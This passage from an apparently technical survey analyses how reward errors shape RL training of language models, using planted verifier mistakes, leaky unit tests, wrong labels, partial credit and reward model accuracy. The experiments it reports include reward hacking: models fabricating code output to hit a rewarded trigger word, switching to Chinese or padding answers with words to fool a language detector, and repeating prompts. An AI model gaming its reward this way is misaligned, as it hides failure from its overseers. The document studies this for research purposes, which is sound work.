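Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, which multiplies each outcome's starting probability by an exponential of its reward. An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Wrong-drawer failures replaced clumsy failures, so they became more common even though successes scored at least as high. Applying this rule requires only attempts by the untrained policy, so the researchers could make predictions before training. For a task of stacking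 a particular cube, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised the rate of that failure from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked and did not raise it in the other two.

### Planted mistakes in an arithmetic verifier

If a verifier gives only 0 or 1 and accepts every right answer, any wrong answer it accepts earns the same reward as a right one. A policy that always gives such wrong answers is therefore as good under the proxy as one that is always right. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied which of these two policies training reaches.

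They used sums of several decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and planted mistakes in the checker. Some mistakes made it reject correct answers in a certain format. Others made it accept any answer that was close enough, or any answer containing a certain word. They trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct on 500 other problems. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.6% and OLMo3-7B scored 16.2%.

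| Planted mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | – |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
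| Accepts any answer with a certain programming word | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly than in clean training but ends near the same level, although OLMo had not fully caught up after 500 steps with random rejections. In a plateau, accuracy stops rising too early, and in a collapse, it falls.

Rejecting one format only delayed the models because they could give the same answers in another. They got around even a verifier that rejected every right answer in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector, after which its accuracy also improved. If a verifier rejected all answers to a whole category of problems, changing how the answers were written would not help.

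With the 10% tolerance, the verifier accepted nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, because the models had learned to get close to the correct answer. Almost all answers in a group then had the same reward, which left no advantages to learn from and caused the plateaus.

The two words led to different results because the models gave a different kind of answer with each. With the polite word, they mostly reasoned as before and put the word at the start. With the programming word, they wrote code and then made up its output, since they could not run it. The logit equation allows for this, because rewarding some answers also makes similar ones more likely. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

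One model, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, never wrote the programming word during training, so the verifier never made the mistake, and accuracy rose as it did with a clean verifier. This is the benign case, in which the verifier misjudges an answer that the model almost never gives.

### Why frequency and advantage predict more than J

J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, determines the direction of learning when mistakes are random, but it predicts the outcome poorly when they are planted. When the verifier rejected all correct answers in English, J started close to 0, yet the models learned. When the verifier accepted the programming word, it rarely made a mistake at first, so J started close to 1, yet training collapsed. J averages over all wrong answers, but the model can move towards the particular ones that the verifier accepts, which raises the error rate.

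The logit equation suggests a better predictor: the starting frequency of the answers that benefit from a mistake, multiplied by their advantage under the faulty verifier. This product is the push that these answers give to their own logits. An answer that always gets a reward of 1 when the average is 0.3 has an advantage of 0.7. If the model gives such answers 13% of the time, the push is about 0.09. At 5%, it would be 0.035.

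The effect on accuracy also depends on whether the answers that spread tend to be right. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, under the true reward, of answers containing the trigger. It is positive if those answers are right more often than the model's other answers to the same problem.

They ran 51 further experiments with OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase that made the verifier accept any answer containing it. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the runs show the pattern:

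| Where the phrase usually appears | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the instructions of the prompt | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| In carrying a subtotal forward | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| In announcing a check | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| In starting an addition | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

J would have started above 0.8 in all four runs. In the first run, the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem. In the third, the phrase was less common and appeared with worse answers, so the model learned to answer correctly without using it. The phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct answers, even when they were rare at the start, and led to plateaus.

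Gupta and Joshi summarise these results as showing that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage times the starting frequency. Egashira and colleagues plotted the two quantities against final accuracy but did not fit a product, and a product doesn't rank these four runs correctly. It is largest in absolute value for the second phrase (0.033), but the first phrase (−0.017) did far more damage. The frequency and the advantage under the faulty verifier indicate whether a mistake will spread at first, while the conditional advantage indicates whether its spread will lower accuracy.

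A further experiment varied the size of the planted advantage by changing how often the programming word worked. When it worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was nearly as good as with a clean verifier. A wrong answer with the word then earned 0.5 on average, which was above the average reward at the start but would fall below it once the model was right more than half the time. When the word worked 80% of the time, wrong answers with the word took longer to fall below the average reward, and Qwen's accuracy fell towards collapse before starting to recover after about step 100.

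The effect of accepting wrong answers also depends on which side of the right answer they fall. Egashira and colleagues restricted the verifier that accepted near misses to those on one side. This halved its mistakes but lowered final accuracy, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided version teaches a model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Using a correct verifier at every tenth step turned the plateaus into temporary delays, but preventing collapse required using one at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers.

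### Unit tests that miss the same bugs every time

The planted mistakes were easy to find and applied to every problem, whereas mistakes in real test suites are usually more scattered. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a standard collection with about three tests per task. Some runs used these tests as the reward, and otherwise identical runs used an extended set with about 105 tests per task. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and thresholds before collecting the data.

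The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. On other problems, scored with the extended tests, the two groups of models ended 0.2 points apart after 400 steps. The analysis put an upper limit of 0.75 points on the difference, well within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. However, training raised scores on those problems by only about 2 or 3 points, so the original tests could have reduced the gain by roughly a third. The main results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and two others of similar size stayed within the same margin.

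The false positives persisted, but their share of the rewarded programs stayed flat, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. When a correct program and a false positive are in the same group of samples, they get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong one. But in about 12% of the groups with a passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so false positives got all the positive advantage. Even so, the models did not settle on a standard wrong program. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

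The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. Zhang could therefore predict which tasks would reward incorrect programs by sampling 16 programs per task before training and counting how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives during training. In the tasks this check flagged, 46% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% in the others.

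Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the main model and confirmed that 48% of the programs were wrong. Most of the rest had failed the extended tests for other reasons, such as faulty tests or time limits. This makes the leak less serious than the raw count suggests, but it also means the study compared two imperfect verifiers.

### Wrong reference answers from the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key causes both kinds of error, since the checker accepts one wrong answer and rejects the right one. By the logit equation, it does the most damage when the model already gives that wrong answer often.

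Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this on maths problems whose reference answers were supposed to be mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They found that 16.4% of these labels were correct, the flaw in earlier experiments mentioned in the previous section, so they removed those labels and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems.

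The model trained on wrong labels scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 10 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its training reward was still 149% higher than with correct labels, because the wrong labels matched answers it already tended to give, so a rising training reward is not evidence that the labels are correct.

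The loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. When given several attempts per problem, the model trained only on wrong labels solved fewer problems than before training. Training had made its mistakes more consistent and its answers less varied.

Replacing the labels with random whole numbers was even worse, leaving accuracy below that of the untrained model. The equation alone would not predict this, since a model's answer rarely matches a random number and the model should therefore learn almost nothing. GRPO's normalisation may be part of the reason, because when a single answer in a group happens to match the label, it gives that answer a large advantage.

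Labels that people get wrong by accident also harm training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, found errors in 62% of them, and corrected those. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### When wrong labels cancel

Some methods train without an answer key, using the model's most common answer to each problem as the label. Training on these labels often works nearly as well as training on correct ones. This is surprising because the most common answer is often wrong, and training then rewards a mistake the model already tends to make.

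One reason is that a wrong label does not make every reward wrong. Suppose a model gives 16 answers. One is right, four agree on the same wrong answer, and the other 11 are wrong and all different. Majority vote wrongly rewards the four that agree and wrongly rejects the right one, but the other 11 rewards are correct. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

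Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give another reason in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update sums the gradients from many prompts, and because the prompts share parameters, the other prompts' gradients also change an answer's logit. In their measurements, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that prompt. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if its gradient points in the same direction as those from other wrong labels.

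They derive how far such labels turn the update away from its correct direction. Let B be the number of prompts, ε the share with wrong labels, ρ_g the average alignment between the correct gradients of two prompts, and ρ_e the average alignment between the errors of two wrongly labelled ones. If the errors are as large as the correct gradients, then

(sideways error / correct update)² = ε × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

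Suppose 30% of labels are wrong and ρ_g is 0.008, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured in one model. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), the sideways error is 31% of the correct update with 256 prompts and 9% with 4,096. If ρ_e is 0.042, the error is 64% with 256 prompts and 68% with 4,096, so a larger batch doesn't reduce it.

Their experiments support this. On five models with up to 8 billion parameters, they compared the update from majority vote with the one from correct labels. After correcting for sampling noise, they could not distinguish the directions of the two updates, which had a cosine of about 1. On one model they also changed 20% of the correct rewards. The cosine stayed at about 1 when they chose these at random, but fell to 0.29 when they rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. When they changed 31% of the rewards by the same rule,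 the cosine was −0.13, meaning the update pointed slightly against the correct direction.

The distinction also fits the other cases, although Wilson and colleagues did not measure them. The programming word helped wrong answers on every arithmetic problem, so its effects added up. The leaky unit tests accepted different bugs in different tasks. Zhu and Kang's labels were also specific to each problem, but in the runs where every label was wrong, no correct signal remained to outweigh them. Zhu and Kang also reused the labels for three passes through the data, and Wilson and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate when training returns to the same prompts.

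Even training on majority-vote labels eventually does worse than training on correct labels. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps with each kind of label, then took the most common of 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem. That answer was right for 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after training on majority votes and 84.5% after training on correct labels. The errors from majority vote were slightly aligned from step to step, so they built up a little faster than unrelated errors would.

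Rewards can become much less accurate over longer runs, because as a model becomes more consistent, more of its wrong answers agree with a wrong majority. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising.

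## Low scores for mediocre answers

Some consistent errors make a proxy better for training than the true reward. In the first section's example, the proxy scores the mediocre answer at −1 instead of 0.8 and scores the other two correctly. Always giving the best answer is still optimal, and training reaches that policy much sooner.

### How the low score redirects training

As the first section showed, training on the true reward initially raises the best answer's logit at a rate of 0.05 and the mediocre answer's at 0.40, because the model gives the mediocre answer ten times as often.

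Under the proxy, the average reward starts at −0.9. The best answer's advantage is then 1.9 and the mediocre answer's is −0.1, so their logits now change at rates of 0.095 and −0.05. Only the best answer's logit rises.

Solving the equations numerically shows how much this matters. Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Time | Best answer (true reward) | Mediocre answer (true reward) | Best answer (proxy) |
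|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 87% | 10% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 96% | 95% |
| 130 | 1.1% | 99% | over 99% |
| 535 | 50% | 50% | over 99% |
| 600 | 95% | 5% | over 99% |

With the true reward, the model quickly learns to give the mediocre answer and then barely changes for hundreds of units of time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the best answer has an advantage of only 0.2. Its probability is about 1%, and the push toward it is the product of the two, about 0.002.

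The same shift occurs in GRPO. In the first section's typical group of 16 answers, the proxy raises the best answer's advantage from 1.08 to 3.87 and lowers the mediocre answers' combined advantage from 6.9 to −2.1.

The low score hinders learning if the model rarely gives the best answer. When a group doesn't contain the best answer, every answer in it gets the same proxy reward, so the group produces no update. The true reward would still favour mediocre answers over bad ones. If the model never gave the best answer, training on the true reward would raise its average reward to 0.8, while training on the proxy would leave it near 0.

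### How long the delay can be

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. The theorem assumes a single prompt and exact gradients with very small steps. The answers' features are independent, meaning that each answer's feature vector has length 1 and a similarity of 0 to every other answer's. There is one best answer, one mediocre answer with a positive reward, and any number of bad answers that share a reward of zero or less. The proxy lowers the mediocre answer's score to that of the bad answers and changes nothing else.

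Let p be the best answer's starting probability. The theorem compares how long the average true reward takes to come within ε of the best answer's reward, where ε is smaller than the gap between the best and mediocre answers:

- with the true reward, at least a constant times p^(−14/13);
- with the proxy, at most a constant times 1/p.

Since 14/13 is more than 1, the first of the two times grows faster as p shrinks, and the difference between them grows without limit.

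The theorem also restricts the starting policy. The mediocre answer must start above 80%, and the bad answers' combined probability must lie between 5% and 10% of the mediocre answer's reward. For rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad answers must start at 4% to 8% combined, and the best answer must start below about one in a million. The bounds also have weak constants. With ε = 0.1, they are about 0.0002 × p^(−14/13) and 200/p, and the first exceeds the second only when p is below about 10⁻⁷⁸. The theorem therefore proves that long delays can occur, but the evidence for delays at ordinary probabilities comes from simulations.

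### Why the best answer loses ground first

The proof for the true reward first shows that the bad answers lose probability as long as the average reward is below the mediocre answer's reward. This is because the bad answers have negative advantages, while the other two answers have positive advantages.

The best answer loses probability too, because its logit rises much more slowly than the mediocre answer's. Shang and colleagues prove this by contradiction. They suppose there is a first moment when the best answer stops losing probability, then show that its probability would still be falling at that moment.

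To bound how far the best answer's probability falls, the proof compares two rates. Let m be the mediocre answer's probability and A its advantage. The best answer's probability shrinks at a relative rate of at least 0.3 × m² × A, and the remainder, 1 − m, shrinks at a relative rate of at most 2.1 × m² × A. Dividing the first rate by the second eliminates time and shows that the best answer's probability must fall at least as fast as (1 − m)^(1/7). By the time the average reward has nearly reached the mediocre answer's reward, the remainder is at most of order p^(14/13), which is less than p.

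Leaving this state is slow because the gradient almost vanishes when one answer has nearly all the probability. The gradient's length is at most proportional to 1 − m, and 1 − m grows at a rate at most proportional to (1 − m)². A quantity x that grows at the rate c × x² from a small starting value x₀ takes time of about 1/(c × x₀) to become large. Here 1 − m starts at p^(14/13), so leaving the state takes time at least of order p^(−14/13).

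With the proxy, all the other answers get the same below-average reward, so only the best answer has a positive advantage. Its probability grows from the start, at a rate of at least p² × (1 − p) × its advantage. The same calculation, now starting from p, gives a time of at most order 1/p.

The lower bound is probably far from tight. In the three-answer example, once the mediocre answer dominates, the bad answer's probability falls at a relative rate of about 3.6 times that probability, and the best answer's falls at half that relative rate. The best answer's probability is then proportional to the square root of the bad answer's, until the bad answer is rare enough for the best answer's decline to stop. For small p, the delay therefore grows roughly as 1/p². It grows faster if several bad answers share the remaining probability.

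The initial reward variance is higher under the true reward than under the proxy, so low initial variance, which is known to slow training, isn't the explanation.

### Simulations and an earlier result

Shang and colleagues simulated the example's rewards with independent features and three bad answers instead of one. The policy initially gave the mediocre answer a probability of 50% and the best answer 5%, 10% or 15%, well outside the range that the theorem covers. With the true reward, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled. When the mediocre answer scored −1, the policy moved directly to the best answer and reached it sooner. The difference in time was largest when the best answer started at 5%. The policy behaved similarly when trained on one sampled answer at a time instead of with exact gradients.

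The stalling was already known. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied the softmax, the standard formula that makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. They proved that maximising expected reward through a softmax is necessarily sensitive to the starting point, an effect they call the softmax gravity well. According to Shang and colleagues, the earlier analysis showed that a policy already concentrated on an inferior answer takes a long time to leave it, but did not establish when training would concentrate the policy on such an answer, or how strongly. The new theorem establishes this for one kind of starting policy.

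As a remedy, Shang and colleagues change the reward, while Mei and colleagues keep it and replace the softmax with the escort mapping. This mapping makes each action's probability proportional to a power of its parameter's absolute value, instead of to the parameter's exponential. Mei and colleagues prove bounds on its convergence rate and report experiments in which it did better than the softmax.

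### When answers share features

If the best and mediocre answers have similar features, a push on one also moves the other, and the low score can lose its benefit. Shang and colleagues simulated this with a feature list of length 1.5 for the best answer and 1 for the mediocre one, and an inner product of 0, 1.06 or −1.06 between them. The bad answers stayed unrelated to both. The logit equation from the previous section gives the starting rates for probabilities of 5%, 50% and 45%:

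| Features of the two answers | Best (true reward) | Mediocre (true reward) | Best (proxy) | Mediocre (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| Similar | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Opposed | −0.31 | 0.35 | 0.27 | −0.15 |

When the mediocre and best answers have similar features and training uses the true reward, rewarding the mediocre answer raises the best answer's logit faster than the mediocre answer's. In the simulation, the mediocre answer then gained less probability and did not keep the policy from reaching the best answer. Giving the mediocre answer a low score would remove most of this benefit, reducing the best answer's initial rate of increase from 0.54 to 0.16.

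Shang and colleagues prove that the time under the true reward is then at most of order 1/p, for starting policies similar to those in the main theorem. They require the inner product to lie between the squared lengths of the mediocre and best answers' feature lists. If the inner product is also above a certain threshold, a low enough score for the mediocre answer prevents the best one from ever overtaking it.

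The formula for the threshold implies that the score has to be below that of the bad answers. If the mediocre answer only ties with them, the threshold is higher than any inner product these lengths allow. Suppose the proxy scores the mediocre answer at −2 in the example, and the inner product is 1.45. The average proxy reward is −1.4, and the best answer's logit changes at

0.05 × 2.4 × 2.25 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.45 = −0.165.

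The mediocre answer's logit changes at a rate of −0.126, so the best answer falls behind and never recovers. The policy ends up always giving the bad answer, since only that one doesn't resemble the heavily penalised answer.

The true reward is worse for training when the mediocre and best answers have opposed features. Every gain for the mediocre answer then pushes the best one down, and the lower bound on the delay rises from order p^(−14/13) to a power of p that can approach p^(−15/13). The proxy lowers the mediocre answer, which helps the best one, so the upper bound on the delay under the proxy is still of order 1/p.

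Training on the true reward can even fail permanently. Shang and colleagues, adapting an earlier proof by Lin and colleagues, give conditions under which the average true reward never reaches the mediocre answer's reward. These conditions hold, for example, when the best and mediocre answers have features of length 1 with an inner product of −0.5, the bad answer has unrelated features of length 0.5, and the starting probabilities are about 5% for the best answer, 57% for the mediocre one and 38% for the bad one. With respective rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the average stays below 0.8 forever. As the mediocre answer becomes more likely, it lowers the best answer's probability so much that the best answer never becomes much more likely than the bad one, and both probabilities shrink toward zero. Some setting of the model's weights would give the best answer almost every time, but gradient training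 from this starting point doesn't find it.

Whether a low score for a mediocre answer is an improvement therefore depends on how the network represents the answers, and a designer can't tell that from the rewards.

### Middling scores for bad answers

Swapping the two rewards makes the beneficial error harmful. Suppose the answer with a starting probability of 50% is as bad as the third, with a true reward of −1, but the proxy scores it at 0.8. The best answer still has the highest proxy score, so the optimal policy doesn't change.

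Training now follows the slow path in the first table. It takes about 600 units of time to make the best answer 95% likely, compared with 17 under the true reward. For most of that time the model almost always gives a bad answer. Its average true reward falls from −0.90 to −0.98 while the proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.8. The true reward recovers only once the model starts giving the best answer. A run that stopped after 100 units would look like ordinary reward hacking, although the proxy's optimal policy is correct. Shang and colleagues obtain the formal result from their main theorem by swapping the proxy and the true reward.

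Language models that grade answers against a rubric, a list of things an answer must contain, can make errors of this kind. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes judges that give credit to answers missing the required information or action, and calls this vacuous credit. For example, if a rubric requires a medical answer to name a specific dose, the judge might accept general advice to follow the prescribed dose. When the vague answer scores the same as a specific one, GRPO gives both the same advantage. If this happens repeatedly, training can reinforce generic statements in place of specific ones. Even when the vague answer scores somewhat lower, the stalling argument applies if the model gives vague answers much more often than specific ones.

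### Partial credit or all-or-nothing rewards

When a task has several requirements, the designer has to decide how much reward to give an answer that meets only some of them. Partial credit is common. For example, *MDP-GRPO* (2026) trains models to follow instructions with several constraints and uses the share of constraints satisfied as the reward.

If only a fully correct answer is useful, the true reward is 1 for full success and 0 otherwise, so partial credit gives a middling score to a bad answer. Shang and colleagues tested whether partial credit causes stalling. They took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, and added the same two constraints to every prompt in a given dataset. In one pair, the answer had to start with a verb, and each word had to start with the next letter of the alphabet. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, with 96 answers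 to each of 16 prompts per step and no KL penalty. One reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

When the model satisfied one constraint much more often than the other at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the probabilities of satisfying each constraint at the start were similar, as with a pair that asked for exactly 13 numbers and a new line for every word, both rewards tended to work well. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern with other pairs.

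Partial credit can reinforce the easier constraint more than the harder one. In a hypothetical group of 96 answers, 80 satisfy only the easier constraint, 15 satisfy neither and one satisfies both. With partial credit, the fully correct answer has an advantage of 3.0, while the 80 partly correct ones have a combined advantage of 31. With the all-or-nothing reward, the fully correct answer has an advantage of 9.7, and all the others have slightly negative advantages.

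Once every answer satisfies the easier constraint, GRPO's division by the standard deviation should help the model move beyond partly correct answers. A single fully correct answer among 95 partly correct ones has an advantage of 9.7 under either reward. But the model has to produce such an answer first, and the earlier push towards partly correct answers may have made fully correct ones rarer.

The all-or-nothing reward is less reliable than this comparison suggests. With the first pair of constraints, the model learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the other half. The outcome varied even between runs with the same random seed, because GPU computations are not perfectly reproducible. A fully correct answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in only about 14% of training steps, so a run depends heavily on a few lucky samples. A designer who needs both constraints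 might accept these odds and repeat failed runs, while one who gets some value from a partly correct answer might prefer partial credit.

The gap in starting probabilities doesn't determine the result on its own, either. In two other pairs, Qwen3-1.7B satisfied one constraint far more often than the other at the start but still learned both quickly with partial credit. One of these pairs required every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both constraints for one pair and failed for the other. Such failures often occurred when the model almost never satisfied both constraints at the start. Feature similarity could explain why partial credit worked here, if learning the easier constraint made the other easier to satisfy, but the experiments did not measure that similarity.

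These tests used models of up to three billion parameters and rather artificial constraints. They show that partial credit can stall training, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

### Starting with partial credit

When a model never succeeds completely, an all-or-nothing reward gives it nothing to learn from. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, first rewarded programs for each test they passed and later only for passing all of them. This two-stage reward helped even when the model had a small chance of passing every test from the start.

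In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on programming puzzles from the Manufactoria collection. A run that rewarded only full success throughout improved slowly and sometimes got worse. A run that used per-test rewards for the first 100 steps, then rewarded only full success, improved faster and more steadily.

This result fits the stalling theorem if programs that pass some tests resemble those that pass all of them, so that rewarding partial success also makes full success more likely. If the two kinds of program were unrelated, as in the three-answer example, a warm-up with partial credit would do harm. In that example, the probability of the best answer falls from 5% to 1.9% after 17 units of time on the true reward, so training on the low score would start from a lower probability. The switch is still useful in either case, because it stops drawing the policy toward partly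 correct answers. A designer can check whether a warm-up helps by measuring whether full success is becoming more frequent.

Other designs limit partial credit without removing it. *ScopeIF* (2026) gives a full point for each satisfied constraint, adds the average of graded scores between 0 and 1 for the failed ones, and divides the total by the number of constraints. With three constraints, an answer that satisfies one and nearly satisfies the other two earns just under 2/3, while an answer that satisfies two earns at least 2/3, so near misses can't outweigh another satisfied constraint. This keeps the answers in the right order, but it doesn't rule out stalling on answers that satisfy only the easy constraints, because training can stall even under the true reward, as in the three-answer example.

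*StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, goes further. It gives credit for reasoning steps that match a reference only if the final answer is right. If each component of the reward lies between 0 and 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.10, for its format. A correct answer in the right format earns 0.35 if none of its steps match and about 1.21 if they all do. Matching steps therefore can't steer training toward wrong answers, but they also provide no guidance until the model gets some answers right.

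### Rewards that suit a limited agent

Research on agents with limited abilities had already shown that the designer's measure of success may not be the best reward to train on. In 2010, Satinder Singh and colleagues formalised the choice of a reward as an optimisation problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the designer in this problem as having a range of environments, a set of possible reward functions and a fitness function that measures success. The best reward is the one that leads the agent to the highest fitness on average. For a limited agent, that reward can differ from the fitness function. Jonathan Sorg, who worked with Singh, called the task of finding it the optimal reward problem in a 2011 thesis.

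The shaping example shows that a limited agent can do better with a reward other than the true one. Suppose an agent in the corridor plans only two moves ahead. From B, the goal is three moves away, so every two-move plan has a true reward of −2, and the agent can't tell which direction is better. With the potential-based bonus, moving right twice earns 4, while moving left and back still earns −2. An agent that could plan three moves ahead wouldn't need the bonus.

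*Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes another case besides limited planning, in which agents can't observe the full state. Such an agent may do poorly if it tries to maximise the reward it observes, and a different reward can help it learn the task. Later work by the same group considered how an agent should divide its computing time between improving its reward and planning its next action.

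The low score for a mediocre answer fits this framework. The limitation here is the learning rule, which moves each logit in proportion to the answer's current probability. A method that could compare all the answers directly would find the best one from the true reward and gain nothing from the error. Shang and colleagues add to the framework by specifying which change to the reward helps a policy gradient method, and when.

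Finding such a reward in practice usually requires a separate measure of success. An early method by Sorg and colleagues used gradient steps to improve the reward, but according to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), it worked only for agents that plan by searching ahead. A 2018 method by Zheng, Oh and Singh extended the idea to agents that learn without a model of their environment. Deliberately lowering the score of a language model's mediocre answers would require knowing which answers are mediocre and that the model can do better.

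The best reward can also change as the agent learns. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives the example of a learner that starts by choosing all actions equally often and, after each change of reward, chooses equally among the actions with the highest reward. The designer first gives the worst action the lowest possible reward and all the others the highest. In each later round, the designer also gives the next-worst action the lowest reward, until only the best action has the highest. With three answers, the mediocre one would get a high score in the first round and a low one in the second.

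That schedule would work poorly for policy gradient training that starts from probabilities of 5%, 50% and 45%. If the best and mediocre answers both scored 1 in the first round, the best answer's logit would rise at a rate of 0.045 and the mediocre answer's at 0.45, and the best answer would soon start to lose probability to the mediocre one. Giving the mediocre answer a low score from the start avoids this.

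## Choosing a reward model by the errors it makes

Developers often have several imperfect reward models to choose from. They usually compare them by counting how often each one ranks answers wrongly. This count doesn't distinguish errors that ruin training from errors that do no harm.

### What ranking accuracy counts

Ranking accuracy is the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the answer annotators preferred above every answer they rejected. With one rejected answer per prompt, random scoring gets 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, mostly uses three rejected answers, which lowers the random score to 25%. Unlike the distances EPIC and STARC, accuracy doesn't require the true reward, only the annotators' choices.

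Accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally. We can compare two reward models on the three-answer example, where the language model starts by giving the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and the bad one 45%.

| Answer | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Bad | −1 | −1 | 0.9 |

Reward models A and B both rank the best answer first, but neither ranks the mediocre answer above the bad one, so each orders two of the three pairs correctly, an accuracy of 67%. Reward model A has the beneficial error from the previous section, and training on it leads straight to the best answer. Under reward model B, the initial average score is 0.855, which puts the bad answer above average and the mediocre one below it. Training first moves probability from the mediocre answer to the bad one, and the average true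 reward falls from 0 to about −0.7 before the policy slowly shifts to the best answer.

### Does higher accuracy produce a better model?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that the best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy rather than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of the language model T5 with PPO to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They stopped training the reward models at different points, which gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

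However, the final judges were three other reward models with accuracies of only 70% to 78%, about the same as the best reward models used in training. The result could partly reflect the judges' errors.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more controlled test. They trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in true reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the true reward.

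Accuracy predicted this ratio moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would imply in a simple case, where the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. An answer's expected true reward is then a fixed share of its proxy score, measured from the average. They computed the relationship numerically, but it simplifies to

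share = cos²(π × accuracy).

An accuracy of 65% gives a share of 21%, 75% gives 50%, and 85% gives 79%. In the best-of-n experiments, some reward models were far from this curve. Stronger selection hardly ever lowered the true reward when it was defined one way, but lowered it for nearly every proxy when it was defined another way, a difference that independent noise can't explain.

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so accuracy should predict performance better under best-of-n than after policy gradient training. Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance under best-of-16. But when they used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, with PPO, the benchmark score was much less informative. Reward models with very low scores gave poor results, while those scoring from 49.8 to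 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Results were much worse when the reward model was built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), however, reports that accuracy measures best predicted performance after training, with a correlation of 0.77. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that this study used direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of answers. A model trained that way has less opportunity to find answers that the reward model overrates.

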